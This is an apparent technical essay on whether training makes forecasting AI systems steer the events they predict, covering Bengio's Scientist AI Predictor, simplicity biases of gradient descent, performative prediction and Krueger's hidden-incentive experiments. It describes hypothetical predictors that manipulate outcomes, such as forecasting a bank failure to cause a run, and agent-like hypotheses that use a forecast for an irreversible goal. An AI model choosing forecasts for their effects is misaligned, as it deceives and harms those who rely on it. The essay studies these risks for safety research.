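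Training must also give the Predictor no incentive to favor one published forecast over another. The developers fix the dataset in advance and never adjust the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after deployment. They may record those events and include them in the training data for a later model. *AI Safety* (2026), which places Scientist AI within a wider safety architecture, contrasts this with current frontier models, whose training rewards outputs for their downstream effects.

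Bengio and colleagues express this requirement as a symmetry. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the system's starting assumptions, swapping them should make no difference to training. They illustrate the same property in a finished predictor with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor gives an upward move any probability between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the true probability. A predictor steering the number towards 5 would forecast mostly upward moves below 5 and mostly downward moves above it. But up and down are mirror images around 0, so a symmetric predictor has to give both the same probability when the number is at 0, and therefore can't steer it towards 5. It could still hold the number at 0, since that target is its own mirror image.

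Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. They group predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan works only if the Predictor underestimates the danger on 40 separate questions, and it has a 50% chance of doing so on each. If the errors are independent, about one predictor in a trillion makes all 40. Even if training multiplied that share by a thousand, the limit would be about one in a billion. Bengio similarly argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small fraction of possible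 predictors.

The assumption that the errors are independent is doubtful, because one compact planning routine could produce all 40. If the routine took 25 bits and each bit halved its chance of appearing, the share would be about one in 34 million instead of one in a trillion. Bengio and colleagues consider such a hidden planner and argue that it would still need a rare pattern of errors. They count any accidental help from training as part of C. But they don't measure C or R for an actual network, and the theorem gives little reassurance if either is large.

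The design is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues say what the relabelling of the data must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it, and they say their symmetry requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour. They also don't plan to start from a pre-trained language model, so evidence about existing models is only indirect evidence about the Predictor.

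## Which measure of simplicity gradient descent applies

Most of the comparisons so far counted the bits needed to write a procedure down, and several assumed that each extra bit halves the chance that training finds the procedure. But gradient descent doesn't count bits, and any bias it has toward simple solutions comes from the network's structure and the route training takes through the possible parameter settings. Researchers have several candidate measures of this bias, which rank the full consequentialist procedure and its influence-blind rivals differently. The evidence that training follows these measures ranges from experiments with a million training runs to almost nothing.

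### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The earlier sum of W, I, S and C is a crude estimate of this quantity. As already argued, this estimate favours blindness by omission if the data don't reward representing the system's influence. If the data do reward it, the estimate probably puts complete blindness and full consequentialism within a few bits of each other.

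A gap of a few bits means little without an agreed programming language. Anyone can run a program from one language in another by adding an interpreter, so the lengths of the shortest programs for a function in two languages differ by no more than the length of an interpreter, which could be thousands of bits. If a language has a built-in command for "the world as it would be if I output p", the full consequentialist procedure is very short, and a programmer may have to write the blind forecaster as a special case of it. In a language whose commands only describe outside objects, the programmer has to define "I" before writing the consequentialist procedure. Mathematics gives no reason to prefer either language, so an argument from program length also needs an argument that neural networks resemble one of them.

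No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so experimenters often use Lempel-Ziv complexity instead. It estimates how much a list of the function's outputs, in a fixed order, can be compressed by using repeated patterns. This measures behaviour, so two networks that always give the same answers have the same Lempel-Ziv complexity, even if one weighs consequences and the other doesn't.

### Program length when a world model already exists

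If pre-training has already produced a world model, the relevant length may be the number of bits that a procedure adds to what the network already contains. W then adds no bits, and neither does I if the first stage of training required it. In that case, blindness by omission loses its advantage, because leaving the influence out no longer makes the procedure shorter. The full consequentialist still has to add a search and a link between the machine in its world model and its present output. A forecaster that only reports its estimate adds neither, and the myopic imitator discussed earlier may need only a single call to an existing function.

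There is some evidence that a trained network needs little extra information to perform a new task. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who adapted a 335-million-parameter language model to a new task. Adjusting only 200 numbers achieved 90% of the performance of full training. At 16 bits each, those numbers take 3,200 bits. This is far too coarse to rank procedures that differ by 20 or 40 bits, and it concerns only one kind of task. Urdshals and colleagues add that the relation between this figure and the complexity of the whole network is unclear.

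### Computation time

A speed prior is a preference for programs that finish quickly. One version adds the logarithm of the running time to the program length:

cost = length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

A consequentialist bank forecaster that tries every whole percentage from 0 to 100 runs its model of the depositors 101 times. Under this formula, that adds only about 7 bits to the penalty. A planner that compares every sequence of 20 actions, with 10 options at each step, would check 10²⁰ sequences, adding about 66 bits. If the penalty grew in proportion to time instead of its logarithm, even the search over 101 forecasts would add a large penalty. Real planners avoid checking most sequences, so these figures are upper limits.

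A speed penalty counts against any model that searches, whether or not it ignores its influence. An LCDT agent searches too, so it has no speed advantage over the full consequentialist. The blind forecaster does have one, because under squared error its best report is simply its probability estimate, so it has nothing to search for. An imitator also avoids searching over its own outputs, although it may have to simulate a person who is searching.

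A network can save time by storing the results of searches. The rule "If the newspaper will publish this, forecast 1" takes one step and produces the same forecast that a consequentialist would reach by comparing outcomes. A strong preference for speed could therefore remove the search without changing the forecast's effects on depositors.

Ordinary training doesn't apply a speed prior. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which rules out procedures that need more, but training doesn't reward it for finding the answer in fewer. Models that write out their reasoning can be an exception. If developers penalise long reasoning, a search that takes many sentences incurs a larger penalty than a direct answer.

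### Circuit size and depth

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple operations in which the results of earlier operations feed into later ones. Its size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain from input to output. A single pass through a neural network is more like a circuit than a program, because the network has no general command for repeating a step.

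A program can express "try all 101 forecasts" in a few symbols, but a circuit that tries them all in one pass needs 101 copies of the depositor model. If one copy takes a million operations, the search takes more than 100 million. The circuit's depth grows much less, because the copies can run in parallel and seven rounds of pairwise comparison are enough to find the best of 101 results. Long plans need deeper circuits, because the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

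Circuit size therefore favours a blind forecaster by a much wider margin than program length does. Two things narrow the gap. First, a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a model that has written several candidate forecasts can evaluate each at its own position without storing extra copies of those parameters. Second, a consequentialist may not have to evaluate every possible forecast. In the bank example with slope 0.75, the best forecast is always 0 or 1, so the system only has to compare two outcomes.

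It is less clear that gradient descent prefers small circuits. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that performed best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data. A large network may use only a small part of its capacity, so this is stronger evidence against parameter count as the measure of simplicity than against circuit size. The two-step questions discussed earlier give some support to the circuit view, since transformers that had to answer immediately seemed to store facts twice where a program would have stored them once.

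### The share of parameter space

Another measure of a function f's simplicity is P(f), the probability that a network computes f when all its parameters are set at random. This probability is f's share of parameter space. If training finds functions roughly in proportion to their shares, P(f) directly describes training's inductive bias.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated these shares for a very small network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

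The shares were extremely unequal and closely fitted a curve in which a function's share is 1/(88.7 × rank), where the most common function has rank 1. On this curve, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can't measure frequencies far below one in ten billion.

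The functions with large shares had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. This agrees with an upper limit from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the network. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, which is close to what the earlier arguments assumed. A simple function can still have a small share, because this is only an upper limit. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that a function's share correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for it (a formula made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs) and with two measures of how much its output changes when its input does. They did not consider Lempel-Ziv complexity fundamental, and thought it an open question which measure best captures the regularities of the real world.

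### Whether training follows these shares

Gradient descent doesn't sample parameters at random, so its bias could differ from that of random sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives one condition under which the two biases would be similar. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. If that noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, SGD could behave like random sampling that favours parameters which fit the data well. Real training noise may not meet this condition.

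Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two directly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images, and stopped when it classified all of them correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images, treating each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers as a function. They repeated this a million times from different random starting points. For comparison, they drew a million samples from a mathematical approximation of the answers given by random networks that happen to fit the training images.

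The two procedures mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. In each case, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability, and a function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other training algorithms, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews.

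A factor of ten corresponds to about 3.3 bits. If the same agreement held for planners, the details of SGD would rarely reverse a 20-bit advantage in parameter share, but could easily reverse a two-bit one. The difference between full consequentialism and complete blindness may be only a few bits, so those details could reverse it.

These experiments couldn't show that simplicity bias causes good performance, because all the networks had that bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it by using ten-layer networks with seven yes/no inputs and a type of unit that makes the bias weaken when the random starting parameters are more widely spread. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the rest. With the narrow spread, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than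 the correct one. With the wide spread, training typically found overly complex functions, and the networks made many more errors than the narrow-spread networks when the correct function was simple. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse as the spread increased.

The weaker bias was still very strong. In the network with the widest spread, Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions of complexity K is proportional to:

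2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely before training. If α is 0.8, the functions at one level of complexity are together about a million (2²⁰) times more likely than those at a level 100 bits simpler.

The same counting applies to consequentialists, although Mingard and colleagues didn't discuss them. Many different goals could lead a full consequentialist to fit the training data. A goal that takes k bits to describe makes any particular consequentialist 2^k times less likely, but there may be nearly 2^k goals of that length. So the chance of finding some consequentialist may hardly fall as the goals get longer, and comparing one blind forecaster with one consequentialist underestimates that chance. The argument only counts goals that would lead the system to behave well throughout training, which may be a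 small fraction of all goals of that length.

### A bank with seven inputs

The seven-input network is large enough for a small version of the bank example. Suppose six inputs describe warning signs at a bank, and the seventh is 1 if a newspaper will publish the forecast. The output is 1 for "the bank will fail" and 0 for "the bank will survive". Historical cases all have 0 in the seventh position, so they determine 64 of the 128 answers. 2⁶⁴ functions therefore get a perfect score in training, and only one of them ignores the seventh input completely.

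If publishing a forecast of failure reliably causes a run, one consequentialist function gives the usual answer in historical cases and predicts failure in every live case. The blind function's answers, in order, are a block of 64 repeated once, while the consequentialist's are the same block followed by 64 ones. Both lists are easy to compress, so a preference for functions with simple outputs doesn't clearly favour either. If the best published forecast varied from bank to bank, the second half of the consequentialist's list would be more complex, and the preference would favour the blind function.

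Ordinary gradient descent might find neither. The change to a weight at each step is proportional to the input it receives, so the weights attached to the seventh input don't change while that input is 0. They keep their random starting values, which add random errors to the network's historical answer when the first live case arrives. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks weights the data don't support, would bring those weights close to zero and make the network blind.

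A language model learns about publication from words that appear throughout its training data, not from a single input that stays at 0 until somebody publishes its answer. Its behaviour in live cases therefore depends on what it has learned about newspapers, depositors and AI systems in other contexts. The functions in these experiments are too small to include a model of depositors or anything like it. A complete table of answers for seven yes/no inputs takes 128 bits, and a single pointer to one of a trillion known algorithms takes 40.

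### The learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how precisely training has to set a network's parameters. Lau and colleagues proposed it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. A trained network's parameters lie in a region of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a network with a lower λ has a larger volume of nearby settings with almost the same loss.

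For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and the loss is x² + y². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just x², y can take any value, so the region is a strip with width proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. In general, a parameter that the data fully determine adds 1/2, and one that makes no difference adds nothing.

Urdshals and colleagues connected λ to description length. They imagine sending someone a dataset in two parts, first a description of a model and then the data in a code based on that model's predictions. They prove that some code of this kind needs only the following length beyond the ideal code for n examples:

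λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded amount

Here m is a whole number that describes the shape of the region and matters much less than λ. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the network's parameters exactly matches the true source of the data. The sender and receiver both know the network's architecture, which plays the role of the programming language. The code gives short descriptions to functions that occupy much of that architecture's parameter space, so it avoids an arbitrary choice of language. With 10¹³ training tokens, log₂ n is about 43, so each parameter that the data fully determine adds about 22 bits.

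A small case shows how complexity trades off against accuracy. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network with 18 parameters that has to squeeze six features into two dimensions and then recover them. One solution arranges five features as a pentagon, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. As an approximation, a learner that samples in proportion to how well each region explains the data prefers the solution with the smaller value of:

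n × loss + λ ln n

With 100 examples, the totals are about 39.1 for the pentagon and 44.0 for the hexagon, so the simpler solution is preferred. With 1,000 examples they are 117.1 and 106.9, and the more accurate solution is preferred, as it is for any number of examples above about 445. These numbers come from treating the loss as a code length and ignoring smaller terms, but the pattern is general. If two solutions have equal loss, the simpler one is preferred, but if their losses differ, enough data will favor the one with lower loss even if it is more complex.

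Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether estimates of λ track compressibility in real language models, using openly available Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at many points in training. They rounded every parameter to one of a limited set of evenly spaced values, then found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Over a large range of training, this number rose linearly with the model's estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). They left some points out of these fits, and they acknowledge that the estimates of λ depend on settings the researcher chooses and probably differ from the true values.

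This is good evidence that λ measures something real in large networks, but weaker evidence that gradient descent prefers a low λ, because the estimates rose as training went on and the models learned more. The test also couldn't detect anything as small as a model of the system's influence. In the earlier illustration, a self-model saved 0.1 bits on perhaps one token in a million. Destroying it would raise the average loss by about a ten-millionth of a bit per token, which is millions of times smaller than the tolerance of 0.5.

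### What the coefficient misses in a consequentialist

λ depends only on the loss in training, which has an odd consequence for the bank forecaster. Consider a consequentialist that runs a search in every case and, because historical forecasts have no readers, always ends up at 0.2. The search has to work correctly for the loss to stay low, so its parameters add to λ. The blind forecaster has no search and a lower λ.

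Suppose a consequentialist runs its search only in live cases. The search never runs on historical data, so its parameters can take any values without changing the loss, and they add nothing to λ. But the surrounding region of parameter space consists mostly of networks in which random changes have broken the search. The loss doesn't favor building the search or preserving it. This resembles Cohen and Hutter's argument that training should replace a decision with a constant if the decision always comes out the same way.

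So λ favours blindness over a search that runs all the time, but gives almost no information about one that stays dormant. Comparing behaviour in live cases would require measuring how much of the surrounding region contains a working search, and nobody has done this for a planner.

### Sensitivity to single inputs

The sensitivity of a yes/no function at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, and average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs. For seven-bit inputs, average sensitivity is 0 for a constant function and about 2.2 for a majority vote. It is 7 for the parity function, which tests whether the number of ones is odd, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Some researchers think that transformers are strongly biased toward functions with low sensitivity.

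Such a preference seems to favour blindness, because the publication input never changes a blind forecaster's answer. But the whole function matters. Return to the bank with six warning signs, and suppose that the historical answer is "failure" for half of the combinations and has an average sensitivity of s. The blind function also has an average sensitivity of s. The consequentialist that announces failure in every live case ignores all six warning signs in those cases, and its average sensitivity is:

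s/2 + 1/2

The consequentialist's average is lower than s whenever s is greater than 1. If a bank fails when at least three of five particular warning signs are present, s is about 1.9 and the consequentialist's average is about 1.4. If failure depends on a single warning sign, both are 1. A preference for low sensitivity can therefore favour the consequentialist when accurate forecasts depend on many details and manipulative ones don't. The advantage shrinks or disappears if the best manipulative forecast also depends on the details of the bank.

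The experimental support is indirect. In the seven-input network, functions with larger shares of parameter space tended to be less sensitive, but they also had lower Lempel-Ziv complexity and smaller Boolean expressions, so the result doesn't show which property matters. In 2020, Mingard and colleagues used a related measure for images, counting those that had a close neighbour with a different classification. Functions with fewer such images were more probable. Their networks were fully connected, convolutional or recurrent, so these results don't establish how strong the preference is in transformers.

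### The order in which a network learns

The measures so far describe the finished network. Training is path-dependent if the result also depends on the order in which the network acquired its abilities.

In the bank example, the expected error on historical data is lowest at a forecast of 0.2. If a new network starts by forecasting 0.5, gradient descent moves the forecast down until it reaches 0.2, where the slope is zero. If the network got there by learning simple facts about banks, gradient descent no longer pushes it to build a search over consequences, even if a search-based procedure would have had a shorter description.

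Suppose the developer had first trained the network to achieve goals in simulated environments, where choosing actions by their results improved its score. The network would already contain a search procedure when training on the bank records began, and adapting it might be the quickest way to reduce the error. This network and one trained without the simulations could reach the same loss on the same final dataset using different procedures.

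The million training runs on handwritten digits are evidence against strong path dependence. Random sampling involves no training history, yet it found nearly the same functions as those runs, in nearly the same proportions. But each run started from a new random network and trained it on one task, so the experiment couldn't detect the effect of learning one ability before another.

Mingard and colleagues also found signs that the dynamics of training matter. They compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical model of gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. The functions this model found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. They suggested that the size of the steps might be responsible, but were still investigating. In their 2025 paper, they attribute much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 to biases from the optimiser, in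 addition to the simplicity bias of random networks.

Gradient descent can also get stuck at a worse solution. In the toy model with six features, a third solution has the same λ as the hexagon, 8.5, but a higher loss of 0.0618. A learner that sampled in proportion to the evidence would favour the hexagon, but gradient descent can slow down or stop at the third solution because the slope of the loss is zero there too. The small transformers that memorised two-step answers seem to have had a similar problem, since they could then have learned the underlying facts only by first getting worse.

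One argument for discounting path dependence is that training may mostly select "lottery tickets", which are small parts of a random network that can learn a task on their own. The order of learning would then matter less, because training would build less of the solution one piece at a time. This is plausible for recognising digits, but it is much harder to believe that a random network already contains a usable planner with a model of depositors. A planner therefore probably depends more on what the network learned earlier.

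### Where the answer changes

| Measure | Procedure it favours | Evidence that training follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Program length from scratch | Blindness by omission, if the data don't reward a self-model | Indirect, from substitutes such as Lempel-Ziv complexity in small networks |
| Program length given a world model | Direct reporting or imitation; full consequentialism and complete blindness are close | Weak: adapting a trained model can take few parameters |
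| Computation time | Blind forecasting without a search | Almost none, since standard training doesn't reward speed |
| Circuit size and depth | Blind forecasting without a search | Weak to moderate, from small networks and repeated facts in transformers |
| Share of parameter space | Unclear: depends on how simple the live outputs are | Strong for small classifiers, untested for planners |
| Local learning coefficient | Blindness over a constant search; no verdict on a dormant one | Strong as a measure of compressibility, weaker as a description of what training prefers |
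| Low sensitivity | Blindness if forecasts depend on few details, otherwise possibly the consequentialist | Correlations in small networks that aren't transformers |

None of these measures favours a selective cut like LCDT's over both alternatives. An agent that makes this cut still has to search, so it has no advantage over the full consequentialist in time or circuit size, and its program must also include the cutting rule.

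Blindness by omission has its clearest advantage when the network starts from nothing and the data contain little about the system. That advantage disappears once an earlier stage of training has added the system's influence to the world model. The remaining difference is the few bits that separate the full consequentialist from a forecaster designed to leave out its own output, and which of the two is simpler depends heavily on the measure. Repeated evaluation adds almost nothing to program length, so the consequentialist can be simpler by that measure. Most of the repetitions do add to circuit size, so by that measure the consequentialist is more complex unless it can share parameters or find a shortcut.

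The share of parameter space, the measure with the best experimental support, could also favor either the consequentialist or the honest predictor, but for a different reason. It depends on the outputs in live cases, and a crude manipulative rule can be as simple as an honest one. Training on historical data alone doesn't reward the network for learning the manipulative rule. Including live cases in the training loss would, because the consequentialist would then have the lower error, and with enough examples even a small difference in error outweighs any fixed difference in complexity.

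## When the training loss itself rewards modelling one's own influence

A full consequentialist has the lowest error on live cases, but adding live cases to the training data does not necessarily reward being one. Training must also credit each forecast with the outcome it helped to cause. Ordinary supervised training doesn't do this because of its gradient, the slope of the loss that gradient descent follows downhill.

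### The gradient with and without influence

In the bank example, let q be the chance that the bank fails. The expected squared error of a forecast p is q(1 − 2p) + p². Raising p changes this error directly. It also changes it indirectly, because more depositors withdraw their money and q rises. The full slope is the sum of both effects:

2(p − q) + (1 − 2p) × f′(p)

Here f′(p) is how fast the chance of failure rises with the forecast, which is 0.75 for this bank. The part 2(p − q) treats the data as fixed, so call it the fixed-data term. The part (1 − 2p) × f′(p) is the influence term. Substituting q = 0.2 + 0.75p gives:

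| Part of the gradient | Value | Where gradient descent leads |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-data term | 0.5p − 0.4 | To 0.8 from any start |
| Influence term | 0.75 − 1.5p | Away from 0.5, to 0 or 1 |
| Sum | 0.35 − p | To 0 from below 0.35, to 1 from above it |

Gradient descent raises the forecast where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive. At a forecast of 0.2, the fixed-data term is −0.3 and pushes the forecast up, because the bank fails 35% of the time once depositors have read that forecast. The influence term is 0.45 and pushes the forecast down, because a lower forecast calms depositors, which makes the bank safer and its survival easier to predict. The sum is 0.15, so a system that followed the whole gradient would move its forecast towards 0. If it started at 0.5, its forecast would move towards 1.

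Supervised training computes only the fixed-data term. The training program receives each outcome as a recorded number, 1 for failure or 0 for survival, and calculates how a small change in the network's parameters would have changed the error for that outcome. The calculation does not include how a different forecast would have changed the outcome.

Abram Demski calls this pattern "partial agency" in a 2019 post of the same name. A system with partial agency optimises in some directions but not in others. The forecaster adjusts its forecast to fit the bank, but does not steer the bank to make the forecast come true.

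An engineer in Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" gives a different reason to expect the machine to be blind to its own influence. The machine's answer is what it expects to observe, so the probability of an event given that the machine predicts it is the probability of the event given itself, which is always 1. If the engineer is right, the machine cannot work out what each possible prediction would lead to, as a consequentialist must. But training could still change its forecasts in response to their effects.

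### Fixed data leave the decision rule open

When developers fix the data in advance, no forecast can affect the outcomes, so f′(p) is zero, the influence term disappears, and the blind and consequentialist procedures tie. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes several other pairs of rules that tie on historical data.

| Rule | Rival with the same training score | Situation that separates them |
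|---|---|---|
| Make this forecast accurate | Maximise accuracy over all forecasts | A forecast can affect which questions come later |
| Maximise accuracy as judged when forecasting | Maximise accuracy as judged after the event | The system can act between the forecast and the event |
| Report the estimated probability | Report whatever scores best | More than one forecast would come true |
| Count only the effects of this forecast | Also count what it implies about forecasts by copies | Several similar systems are making forecasts |

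These differences could matter a lot. An oracle that maximised its total accuracy would score better with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimised its total error would do best if nobody asked it anything. Or suppose that an event would have a probability of 0.8 if a system forecast 0.8, and 0.3 if it forecast 0.3. A system that reports its estimate has no basis for choosing between the two forecasts, but one that minimises expected squared error chooses 0.8, because the expected error is 0.16 for that forecast and 0.21 for the other.

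One of the post's two writers thought an oracle would more likely than not learn to treat each forecast separately, but noted that no gradient pushes towards this and that nobody could guarantee it or test for it.

Training only on forecasts that nobody saw, as Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed, also removes the influence term. According to the post, the term could return if users who get no answer rephrase the question and act on the second answer. The hidden forecast's outcome would then depend on a forecast that people saw.

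The other route involves two developers, each with an oracle that assumes its own forecasts stay hidden. Suppose each oracle expects depositors to read the other's forecast. Each then sets its forecast to 0.2 plus 0.75 times the other's, and both equations hold only when both forecasts are 0.8. This is the self-consistent forecast, even though each oracle ignores its own influence.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has affected

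Many developers regularly publish forecasts, record what happens, retrain their models on the new records, and publish again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues prove that this retraining converges to a single self-consistent model if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the model's influence is weak enough.

For a single forecast and squared error, the influence is weak enough for retraining to converge if the slope of the response is below 1. The bank's slope is 0.75, so retraining follows the earlier sequence from 0.2 towards 0.8, reaching about 0.77 after ten rounds. Perdomo and colleagues also prove convergence for a developer who takes one gradient step per round instead of retraining fully. That guarantee requires weaker influence than in the bank example, but we can see from the fixed-data term that small steps lead to 0.8 here too.

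Retraining can fail to settle on a forecast if the response to forecasts is abrupt. Suppose a government rescues the bank whenever the published chance of failure is at least 0.5, and lets it fail otherwise. After a forecast of 0, the bank fails, so retraining moves the forecast to 1. The government then rescues the bank, so retraining moves the forecast back to 0, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

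Retraining also corrects a consequentialist. If the model forecasts 1, the bank fails 95% of the time, so the best forecast for those records is 0.95. After the model publishes 0.95, the bank fails about 91% of the time, so the next round lowers the forecast again, and it eventually approaches 0.8. Each round reduces the error on the recorded data, but over all the rounds the error on live cases rises from 0.05 to 0.16, because the updates do not credit the model for making the bank fail.

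This form of training therefore distinguishes between the procedures, but it favours neither a fixed forecast of 0.2 nor a forecast of 1. A system that models its influence and looks for a forecast that will come true gives 0.8 immediately, and retraining doesn't change it. A forecaster with no self-model also reaches 0.8 after enough rounds, but it has to learn again whenever depositors change their behaviour. A self-model could therefore reduce errors between rounds, though this training doesn't reward choosing a forecast for its results.

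The bank-run function has self-consistent forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If each round of training treats the latest data as fixed, a model that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1 and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than maximising the score, because the forecast is honest and the model's starting point, rather than a goal, determines which forecast it reaches. The bank may still fail because of where training happened to begin.

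Later work extends these results to stronger and less regular influence. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a connection between stability and low regret, with no assumptions about how predictions change the data. Regret is usually how much worse a learner did than the best fixed model would have done on the data that actually arrived, so improving the data does not in itself lower regret. The theorem does not imply that retraining always settles on one model, since a single stable model may not exist.

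Language models go through a similar loop when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. A 2023 survey that shares its main title, *Performative Prediction*, with Perdomo and colleagues' paper describes a proof that retraining generative models on their own data converges if that data makes up a small enough share of the training set. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects its results on language-model retraining to the same kind of stability. This work is about where training settles, and a model blind to its own influence can settle at a self-consistent point as easily as one that understands it.

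### Finnveden, Maxwell and selection by results

Finnveden disagreed with Maxwell about a predictor scored on events that happen after its forecasts. He argued that training keeps whatever scores well, whether or not it is a dualist. A dualist whose published forecasts turned out wrong would score worse than a model that could represent its own behaviour correctly and find self-consistent forecasts.

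Maxwell replied that SGD only reduces the loss on its dataset and does not simulate how a forecast will affect anyone. He accepted that records of the machine's past forecasts might show that they made events less likely. But he thought this would not help much, because the machine does not have access to its next forecast in advance.

Finnveden thought Maxwell was imagining a different kind of training. A company could have the model predict the future, calculate the loss after the events had happened, and believe that this was ordinary supervised learning. But the model's forecasts would affect the data used to judge them. Maxwell said this sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden pointed out that developers can use SGD for that too, and Maxwell agreed and said he had been thinking about supervised learning.

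If the company treats each outcome as a recorded number, the gradient update contains only the fixed-data term, as Maxwell said. The forecast still moves to 0.8, so Finnveden was right that training on future events leads to self-consistent forecasts. This doesn't show that the model has stopped being a dualist, because a forecaster that doesn't model its own influence also reaches 0.8.

Finnveden also asked what would happen to an algorithm that made a random change at every step, in proportion to how wrong it had just been. He was fairly confident that it would end up looking for self-consistent forecasts, but the bank example suggests that it would favour the consequentialist's forecast of 1 over the self-consistent forecast of 0.8. If each change is proportional to the gap between the forecast and the outcome, the average squared change is proportional to the expected squared error, which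 is 0.16 at a forecast of 0.8 and 0.05 at a forecast of 1. The algorithm would tend to stay near 1 for longer because it makes smaller changes there.

The same thing happens when a developer runs several complete models and keeps the one with the best live results. Nobody has to calculate the influence term, because each model's score already includes the effects of its forecasts. If the self-consistent forecaster and the consequentialist each made forecasts for 100 similar, independent banks, the average gap between their scores would be more than three times its standard error, so the developer would almost certainly keep the consequentialist. This is why Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between versions of their Predictor based on what happens after deployment.

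Selection can also take place inside a single predictor. In Vanessa Kosoy's example, a predictor drifts towards a self-fulfilling prophecy as hypotheses gain probability by making predictions that help cause the predicted outcome. Kosoy added that some hypotheses might themselves be agents. Such a hypothesis could gain probability by predicting correctly, then use one forecast to cause an irreversible change that served its own goal.

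### Krueger's experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this kind of selection changes what a system learns. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. An incentive is hidden if pursuing it would improve the system's score but the learning algorithm does not lead the system to pursue it.

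They built two very simple tests. In the supervised one, the system predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best immediate prediction is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no randomness on the next step. The high prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now. A system fails the test if it accepts that extra error to make the next step easier.

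The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. In each round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers trained the agent only on its immediate reward, so it should have defected. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the agent has learned to give up immediate reward for later reward.

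Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, slightly changing the settings that control how each copy learns. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although the loss and the rewards were the same as before.

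One explanation is that population-based training evaluates learners over a longer period than the learners' own updates do. The researchers tested this by replacing population-based training with another outer algorithm, which rewarded the total over the last T steps. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step, so a longer period cannot be the whole explanation.

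Krueger and colleagues suspected that correlation also contributed. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to appear alongside high rewards. To test this, they used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the average reward of each action, with no outer selection and no weight on future reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. A system trained to maximise only immediate reward can therefore still behave in ways that take advantage of its effects on later steps.

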